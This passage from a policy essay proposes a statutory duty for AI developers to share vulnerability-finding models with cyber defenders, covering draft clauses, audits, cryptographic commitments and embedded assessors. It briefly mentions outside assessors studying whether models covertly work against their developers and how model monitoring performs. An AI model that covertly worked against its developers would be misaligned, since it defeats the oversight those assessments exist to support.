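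The Senate draft is less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, which might stop a state from imposing its own duty to share.

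A duty of care could indirectly encourage some sharing. A developer facing a lawsuit after a major attack would want to show that it had warned the obvious victims and offered them help. But it would have more reason to help a national power grid, where an attack could be catastrophic, than a town whose water plant might be out of service for three days.

A separate Senate proposal would have given federal agencies 45 days of access to models, but it stalled. That access would have helped defenders only if the agencies had shared findings or fixes.

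The September accord is weaker still. President Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies would review risks internally and bring in outside auditors. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear on the day it was agreed.

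OpenAI argues that the United States needs mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, because AI is speeding up its own development. Its June blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, before public release, though CAISI could not block them. Its October blueprint focuses on cyber defence, and OpenAI urges governments to act during the current "defender's window". To turn these proposals into a duty to share defensive capabilities, a legislature would still have to specify the recipients, the date and the penalty.

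### Five ways to bind a developer

A government could rely on a developer's published commitment, buy access, make sharing a condition of its contracts, make it a condition of a model's release, or impose a statutory duty with penalties.

| Form | Who pays | Who enforces it | How fast it can start | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published commitment | Developer | Mainly public opinion | Days | The developer narrows it or ends it |
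| Public purchase | Taxpayers | The agency that signs the contract | Months after the money is available | The developer won't sell early access, or funding stops |
| Condition of government contracts | Developer at first, then partly taxpayers through higher prices | Contracting agencies | Months | Developers with little government business ignore it |
| Condition of release | Developer, and customers who have to wait | An agency with power to hold back a model | Weeks if informal, probably a year or more by statute | It misses models that never go on general release |
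| Statutory duty with penalties | Developer, unless the law provides payment | A regulator and the courts | Probably a year or more | The developer pays the fine or complies only on paper |

A published commitment can start immediately and be large, as OpenAI's $1 billion offer was, but it is also easy to weaken. A company that has promised "support for frontline defenders" can keep its promise with credits that expire unused. A government could ask the company to publish the number of recipients, the form of help and the dates. It could also ask the company to sign contracts that recipients, such as utilities, could enforce.

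IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out ways for governments to support voluntary sharing, including incentives for developers that help important defenders, grants and training for the defenders, and direct services such as those CISA already provides. These would address the shortage of staff better than any promise from a developer, but they wouldn't help much if the developer preferred to give its newest model to a large bank.

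Public purchase has the same limit. The government can buy whatever is on sale, and a utility may get most of what it needs from a model that is already public. But money alone can't guarantee a head start, because a developer may refuse to sell an unreleased model or may set a price the agency can't pay. A purchasing agency should ask for a fixed delivery date, human support and the right to use a contractor, and should tie part of the payment to completed repairs so that the seller has a reason to finish them.

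Tillipman, who studies government procurement, describes how contract conditions can turn voluntary federal standards into requirements. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. It soon became practically necessary for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. An agency can start by giving bidders extra credit for taking part in a programme and later make participation compulsory.

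The conditions can also reach companies that never sign a government contract. A 2026 Department of Energy clause on AI applies to subcontractors at every level, and main contractors have their own legal reasons to pass requirements on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing would cost a developer $15 million a year and its direct federal business earns $10 million in profit. The developer would do better to give up that business than to share. But if it also makes $20 million in profit from sales to government contractors, and the same condition applies to those sales, it would do better to share.

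FedRAMP, however, concerns the security of a service the government is buying. Requiring an AI supplier to help a volunteer software project has much less to do with the purchase, so a court might be more sceptical if an agency imposed that condition on its own. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the condition into law. It did so for accessibility in section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers then made the same products for everyone.

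Tillipman's main worry is that this kind of rule can develop out of public view, through secret benchmarks and the terms of individual contracts. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology, although a court temporarily blocked both measures. Another developer might accept a sharing condition mainly to avoid similar treatment, and would then have little reason to question a poor choice of recipients.

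A condition of release is the easiest form of the duty to enforce, because the developer wants to sell its model and can't do so until defenders have had access to it. No regulator needs to prove damage or collect a fine. But the condition has no effect on a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to release generally. It also gives officials power over one of the most valuable products in the economy, and they could use that power for other purposes.

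A statute with penalties can cover restricted models, name the recipients and survive a change of government. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter violations. If a developer would earn $200 million by releasing a model a month early, it could pay a fixed fine of $20 million and still be $180 million ahead. A fine for each day of early release would work better, and so would a court order to stop the release.

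Public purchase is probably the best first step for a government starting now, because small defenders need engineers and a developer is unlikely to pay for many of them. A statute is the better way to secure early access. It can set a fixed waiting period before release, which is almost as strong as a release condition but doesn't require an official to approve each model. Contract conditions could secure early access until the statute passes, provided that the government publishes them.

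### The clauses of a workable law

The draft clauses below are short enough to argue about, and a real statute would need many more definitions.

> **Trigger.** This Act applies to a model that is substantially better at finding vulnerabilities or building exploits than any model attackers can already obtain. The duty begins when the developer first lets anyone outside the company use the model for anything other than testing.

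A duty that began only at general release would miss restricted models. One that began at the end of training would make developers share a model before they had tested it or built safeguards. The proposed wording would let a developer avoid the duty by using a model only inside the company. That seems acceptable, since attackers couldn't use the model unless they stole it.

Developers need to know whether a model is covered. Tillipman would publish the standard but keep the test questions confidential. CAISI would be in charge, and the National Security Agency would supply classified details of threats. A published standard is better than a secret threshold because developers could plan for it and courts could review it.

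CAISI may not have enough staff to assess every model in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed evaluations, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry them out. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Under a duty to share, the developer's own published assessment should apply until CAISI finishes, so that defenders don't lose their head start because CAISI is short of staff.

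> **Recipients.** The regulator shall publish criteria for public agencies, infrastructure operators, maintainers and contractors acting for them. The developer shall offer each recipient the form of help listed for its class and give written reasons for any refusal.

Published criteria would make favouritism harder. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing like that has come to light, but the current framework's secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to detect.

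The June order does not give refused applicants a right to sue. A duty could include that right, but a lawsuit would usually take longer than the head start. An appeal to the regulator, decided within ten working days, would be more useful to a utility. The courts could still hear claims that the regulator had applied the criteria unfairly.

> **Timing.** Eligible recipients shall have 90 days of use before general release. The regulator may shorten this period for a small gain in capability or extend it to 180 days for a large one. Any government testing shall run during the same period.

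A waiting period differs from a licence because the developer needs only to wait, and no official can refuse permission. Developers will still object that it is licensing under another name, and the power to extend the period does bring it closer to a licence. The regulator should therefore have to order any extension early, perhaps by day 30, and give public reasons that the developer can challenge.

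Running government testing during the defenders' head start protects that head start, but some defenders get the model before testers have finished. The developer could share only findings and fixes for the first two weeks, then give defenders access to the model once early tests were complete. Most maintainers would probably lose little from this delay.

> **Price.** Maintainers and small public or nonprofit operators use the model for free. Others pay no more than the ordinary commercial price. Public funds cover checking, repair and installation.

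In the earlier cost example, 5,000 small utilities and 1,000 software libraries use the scheme in a year. At Anthropic's April prices, their tokens would cost about $9.4 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Their staff time would cost about $84 million. A law stating simply that "the developer pays" would cause a much larger dispute than one that made the developer pay only for use of the model.

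Developers might also argue in an American court that free access takes their property without compensation. Payment from larger recipients and a yearly limit on free use would probably weaken that argument. Without a limit, a few projects running very deep searches could use up capacity that others needed.

> **Liability protection.** A developer is not liable for misuse by a recipient that this Act required it to admit, if the developer made the required checks and acted promptly on signs of misuse. A recipient is not liable merely because it received a finding, if it took reasonable steps in response. Neither protection covers recklessness or deliberate harm.

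Suppose a criminal takes over a utility's account and uses the model to attack a hospital. The developer would be protected if it noticed the strange activity and closed the account within an hour, but not if its monitoring system had raised an alarm three weeks earlier and nobody had checked it. The developer would therefore still have a reason to be careful, which a complete exemption would remove.

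OpenAI itself opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that this is a single principle and that turning it into a standard is the hard part. The wording above is a start, but "promptly" would need a specific time limit, which could reasonably be stricter for large developers than for small ones.

Recipients need protection for a different reason. After an attack, a lawyer could use a written report of a flaw against the utility that received it, or against a volunteer with 40 unread reports. A cautious recipient might refuse free help to avoid officially knowing about its weaknesses. Protecting recipients who make a reasonable effort removes this incentive, while a utility that ignored a serious warning for a year would still be liable.

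Victims bear the cost of any protection from liability. In the example, the hospital could not recover its losses from the careful developer and would probably never find the criminal. A small charge on each covered developer could finance a compensation fund, though insurers may be able to compensate victims more cheaply.

> **Exceptions.** A developer may suspend a recipient on evidence of misuse or poor security, and must tell the regulator within two days. If a government order prevents access, the duty pauses only as far as the order requires, the head start stops running, and the developer must offer any lawful substitute.

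Under this clause, Anthropic would not have broken the law in June by suspending Mythos 5. The 19 lost days would have extended a 90-day head start that began on 9 June from 7 September to 26 September. During the suspension, Anthropic would have had to offer an older model, findings or fixes wherever it legally could.

The law should also limit orders that restrict a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The government should also have to explain why an order covers vetted defenders, since the reported problem in June was with the public model's safeguards.

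Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have been drafting a scale that could help officials decide how serious a bypass is. It measures how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. A government could agree to suspend defenders' access only when a bypass scores above a certain threshold. Because the companies writing the scale would face the restrictions, a public body should set that threshold.

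A conflict between two governments is harder to resolve. If the EU obliged Anthropic to serve a German utility and the United States forbade it, European law could not override the American order. The EU could either accept fixes from Anthropic instead of access to the model, or fine Anthropic for obeying its own government. Accepting fixes is better for the utility, because fines would probably lead developers to withhold products from Europe.

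> **Expiry.** The duty for a model ends at general release, or when the regulator finds that an equally capable model is freely available without effective safeguards. The Act expires after four years unless the legislature renews it.

Without the second condition, a developer would have to maintain special access to a restricted model long after attackers had something as good. But ending access abruptly could leave a maintainer halfway through a repair, so recipients should keep it for perhaps another 30 days to finish work they have started.

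A four-year term would cover several generations of models and give the legislature results to examine. Developers may want the whole Act to expire sooner, and utilities may hesitate to train staff for a scheme that might end. Tillipman observes that federal risk frameworks tend to outlast the administrations that create them, so without an expiry date, the duty would probably remain even if it helped very few defenders.

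## Checking that sharing took place

A developer that has opened accounts for 1,000 utilities can truthfully report that it shared its model with them, even if no utility has fixed anything. A regulator therefore needs to break the developer's claim into smaller ones and check each.

| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The right recipients got in | Records of applications, admissions and refusals | They omit organisations that never heard of the offer |
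| They got in on time | Access logs | The developer keeps the logs, and an open account may not work |
| They got the promised model | Tests of the shared model against the internal one | The developer may recognise the tester and treat it better |
| They used it | Usage logs and recipients' own statements | Heavy use may achieve nothing, and recipients may be afraid to complain |
| Findings reached people who could fix the flaws | Dated reports, acknowledgements and cryptographic commitments | Nobody outside can see a finding that the developer never recorded |
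| Operators installed the fixes | Public vulnerability records, scans and visits | Public records stop at the fix's release, and scans miss internal machines |

If a developer shares findings or fixes instead of the model, the auditor doesn't need to check claims about which model the recipients got or whether they used it.

### Recipients and dates

The auditor should start with the regulator's list of eligible organisations, because the developer's records show only those that applied. The auditor also needs to see the refusals and the reasons for them. Aspen Digital has warned that when developers decide in private, the organisations they leave out can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships.

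An auditor could check for favouritism by comparing similar applicants. Under its plan for critical flaws, OpenAI weighs an organisation's protective role, the time it needs to act and its ability to handle sensitive information. Zorz reports that OpenAI promises to apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. If OpenAI admitted one regional hosting company and refused another of the same size, the auditor could ask why.

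Access logs usually record when the developer created an account and when the recipient first got a useful answer. Only the second date shows that access had begun. The developer could alter its own logs, so the system should also automatically send each recipient a receipt. The auditor should then compare a random sample of receipts with the logs.

Recipients can report problems that don't appear in the logs, such as a filter that refuses every useful request. But a utility that depends on the developer's goodwill may keep quiet, and a utility that is satisfied with its model may not know that a better one exists. The auditor should interview recipients in confidence and publish only the totals.

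### Testing whether recipients got the promised model

In a model equivalence test, the auditor gives the shared model and the developer's internal version the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget, and compares how many each completes. The tasks should cover finding flaws and, where the recipient's tier allows it, building exploits. The auditor should write new tasks each time, since the developer could train a model on the old ones.

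The auditor should test the shared model through an account that looks like an ordinary recipient's. The test then includes the filters and limits that recipients face, and the developer can't easily give the auditor something better. The auditor should also repeat the test during the head start, because a developer can change the model without changing its name.

Small tests can mislead. Suppose the internal version completes 60% of the tasks and the shared one 45%. With $n$ tasks, the 95% margin of error on that 15-point gap is roughly:

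$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40+0.45\times0.55}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the gap could be luck. With 500 tasks, the margin falls to about 6 points, and the developer would need to explain the gap.

A law also has to define "internal version", because a developer nearly always has a stronger model in training. A reasonable definition is the strongest form of the covered model that the developer's own security staff or any outside partner can use.

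These tests can catch a large, lasting difference, but they would probably miss a developer that switched to a cheaper model only at busy times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently check which model answered them, and that judging by the output alone is unreliable. Anthropic and its collaborators have built a prototype, FlashProve, to address this. The provider first commits to one exact model, then proves mathematically that this model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's parameters.

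An auditor could combine the two methods by testing the committed model once against the internal version. Recipients could then use the proofs to check that they were still getting the model the auditor had tested.

FlashProve takes too much computing to use on every request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check. The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip, so proving the 210-million-token library search in the earlier cost example would take one chip about 22 days. Proving a random one in 1,000 requests would add only about 7% to the computing, but the developer must be unable to predict which ones the auditor will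 choose.

The prototype has other limits. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match. Even a perfect proof would show only which model produced a reply, not whether a separate filter had blocked the recipient's earlier requests or whether the developer had committed to a weak model.

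### Following the findings

Usage logs can show that a recipient ran the model, but the number of tokens used is a poor measure of the result. A utility could use millions of tokens on the wrong equipment, while a software maintainer might find a serious flaw with a few thousand. It is more useful to check whether the recipient finished searching the systems it meant to protect, and what happened to the results.

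For each confirmed finding, the auditor needs the date of discovery, the date of the report and an acknowledgement from someone who can fix the flaw. A public notice like Project Zero's, which names the product and the reporting date, would let outsiders check part of this without learning the flaw's details.

A delay between finding a flaw and reporting it isn't always the developer's fault. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report to open-source maintainers. It said it was trying to report them as quickly as possible, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. An auditor would have to see those requests before deciding whether the delay was reasonable.

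### How a cryptographic commitment works

The auditor also needs to know that the developer hasn't changed the date of discovery afterwards. A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it had a finding by a certain date, without revealing the finding until a fix exists. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes down the finding, including the affected software, the flaw and how to reproduce it.
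2. It adds a long random number. Without one, an attacker could write out likely findings and test whether any of them produced the published fingerprint.
3. It puts the text and the number through a hash function, which turns any input into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different fingerprint.
4. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere that lets outsiders confirm the date, such as a public log that another organisation runs.
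5. Once people have had time to install a fix, it publishes the text and the random number.
6. Anyone can put them through the same function and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

In symbols, the developer publishes $c = H(r \parallel m)$, where $m$ is the finding, $r$ is the random number, $\parallel$ means joining the two, and $H$ is the hash function. It later reveals $r$ and $m$. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the finding from $c$, or to write a different finding that gives the same $c$.

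Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprint of a finding on 1 June, reports the flaw to the software's maintainer on 20 September and reveals the text of the finding in December. If the text's fingerprint matches the one published in June, the developer had the finding by 1 June, and a regulator can ask why it waited 16 weeks to report it.

Anthropic already does something like this with its disclosure ledger, which contains a fingerprint for each finding, made with the standard hash function SHA-3-512. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a finding, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a "date committed". Anthropic adds details as disclosure proceeds.

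The ledger's dates are its weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the fingerprint or first listed it. An entry dated June that first appeared in September would prove only that Anthropic had the finding by September. This could easily matter because Anthropic did not update the ledger for most of the summer. Sending each fingerprint to an outside log on the day of discovery would solve the problem with almost no effort.

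A recent case shows why dates matter. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that their statement dates the discoveries only to "recent months" and that the companies won't publish their methods. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but only a fingerprint dated by an outside party would let the public check later how long each company had known.

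The weaknesses probably don't undermine the ledger itself. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use the SHA-3 family of hash functions.

### Findings that a developer never committed

Outsiders can't use commitments to detect a finding that the developer never hashed. If a developer finds 100 flaws, commits to 60 and later reveals all 60, every fingerprint will match. The other 40 flaws have no fingerprints, so an outsider can't tell from the commitments that the developer found them.

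The best remedy is to have the search system commit to every candidate automatically, which takes the choice away from the developer's staff. The system could number each entry and include the previous fingerprint in each new one, so that nobody could remove an entry later without breaking the sequence. An inspector could then compare the entries with records of computer use. If the system had searched 1,000 projects but the log had entries for only 600, the inspector could ask about the other 400.

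A regulator could also plant flaws in private test projects and mix them in with the software the developer scans. If earlier tests suggest that the model should find about 30 of 50 planted flaws and only 12 appear in the log, the developer may be holding findings back or may have run a shallower search, and the regulator would want to know about either. Neither method would catch a developer that ran a separate search on computers the regulator didn't know about.

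### Checking that operators installed the fixes

Public vulnerability records, which Mosk used to study early access, are good evidence that a vendor has released a fix but not that users have installed it.

Public advisories also don't cover every fix. Of the 75 serious flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched by 22 May, only 65 had advisories, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed ten.

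Internet scans examine the systems that need protection more directly. A scanner such as Censys can connect to public servers and estimate which ones still run old software. But Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its main version number, so a safe server may look vulnerable. A plant's pump controllers should not be reachable from the internet, so an outside scan can't show whether the operator has repaired them. Somebody has to check those from inside the plant.

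Zorz reports that OpenAI has described a future in which constant scans of the whole internet would alert the owners of vulnerable sites or even repair the sites automatically. The scans would provide excellent evidence of whether fixes had been installed, but they would also produce a constantly updated list of targets. An auditor should therefore receive totals and perhaps a small sample to check, not the full list.

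### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Several of these checks need somebody inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit outside assessors to examine risks from their models, but neither company's stated remit for the assessors includes checking whether defenders get access.

Anthropic went further on access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto a report.

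That is an improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the new arrangement and published it on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't, and it removed nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted and say which evidence it couldn't discuss. The right to disclose redactions is useful for any auditor because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

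OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as covering alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
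| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Samples from that run and related monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

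Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Several researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers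 warned in early December that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

A law could extend assessors' remit to cover sharing with defenders. They would need to see the application queue, the access logs, and the record of findings, and to use the internal model enough to run an equivalence test. They should also be able to talk to the staff who vet applicants, since those staff know why the queue is slow.

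Most of this is less commercially sensitive than the training methods METR studied, so redactions should do less damage. But one of Transluce's terms, a bar on publishing results about internal models, would ruin an equivalence test. An assessor who found that the shared model was weaker than the internal one couldn't tell the public. The law should at least let assessors publish whether the developer passed.

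### Complying in name only

A developer that wanted to satisfy the wording of a duty while giving little away would have several options:

- It could supply a weaker model, or the right model with filters that refuse most security work. The gap between OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red tiers shows how large the difference can be.
- It could set tight usage limits. At 1 million tokens a day, the 210-million-token library search would take seven months, more than twice as long as a 90-day head start.
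- Vetting could take so long that little of the head start remains.
- It could offer credits that expire unused or can't pay the contractor who would do the work.
- Findings could arrive too late to help. The developer might report minor flaws promptly and keep the serious ones until the last week, or send thousands of unchecked reports at once so that maintainers overlook the few that matter.

An honest developer could do most of these things by accident. Careful vetting is slow, computing capacity runs short, and a maintainer may have asked for fewer reports. The regulator should therefore set measurable standards that don't depend on intentions. Examples are the median time from application to first useful answer, the share of recipients that completed a full search, and the median time from confirming a flaw to reporting it. The regulator would consider intentions when setting a penalty.

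The developer should also publish these figures separately for utilities, maintainers and large companies. If 500 software companies got access within two days while 40 water utilities waited two months, the median across all recipients would be two days or less, which would hide the utilities' delay.

### An audit of 100 utilities

In this invented example, 100 water utilities are eligible for a developer's new model during a 90-day head start. Each has at least one serious weakness that the model could find. The developer meets the timing standard for a utility if that utility gets access with at least 60 days left. The auditor follows all 100 utilities and at each stage counts only those that passed every earlier one.

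| Stage | Utilities left | Share of previous stage | How the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100 | | The regulator's list |
| Received an invitation | 90 | 90% | Phone calls |
| Applied | 60 | 67% | Application records |
| Admitted | 57 | 95% | Approval records |
| Got in with at least 60 days left | 44 | 77% | Access logs and receipts |
| Got the promised model | 40 | 91% | Equivalence tests |
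| Completed a full search | 22 | 55% | Usage logs and interviews |
| Got a serious finding to somebody who could fix it | 16 | 73% | Dated acknowledgements |
| Had a tested fix available | 12 | 75% | Supplier's or contractor's records |
| Installed the fix before the head start ended | 8 | 67% | Checks inside the plant |

The developer can truthfully announce that it admitted 95% of applicants. Only 8% of eligible utilities fixed a serious weakness in time.

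Admitting more applicants would hardly have helped. If the developer had admitted all 60 and the same proportion had passed each later stage, the final number would still have been about eight. If contractors had run the searches, so that 36 rather than 22 of the 40 utilities with the right model completed one, the number would have risen to about 13.

Even 8% may overstate the programme's effect, because some of the eight utilities might have fixed the same weaknesses without the model. Only a comparison with utilities still waiting for access could show whether they would have. The auditor should also report how many people each utility serves, because helping eight large cities would protect far more people than helping eight villages.

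For a programme with 5,000 eligible utilities, the auditor could follow a random sample of 100. If eight of them installed a fix in time, the share for the whole programme would probably be between about 4% and 15%. That range is imprecise, but narrow enough to show that most utilities got no protection in time.

The audit also helps to separate the developer's failures from everyone else's. Ten utilities got no invitation, three applied and were turned away, 13 got access too late and four got the wrong model. The developer should have to explain those 30 cases, though it may have had good reasons for the three refusals. The other 62 utilities dropped out because they didn't apply, didn't finish a search, couldn't reach anyone who could help, or had no fix or no time to install one. Fining the developer for all 62 would be unfair, since it doesn't employ the utilities' engineers or write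 their suppliers' software. But 30 of the 62 didn't apply, and if many of them told the auditor that the form was too long, the regulator could require a shorter one.
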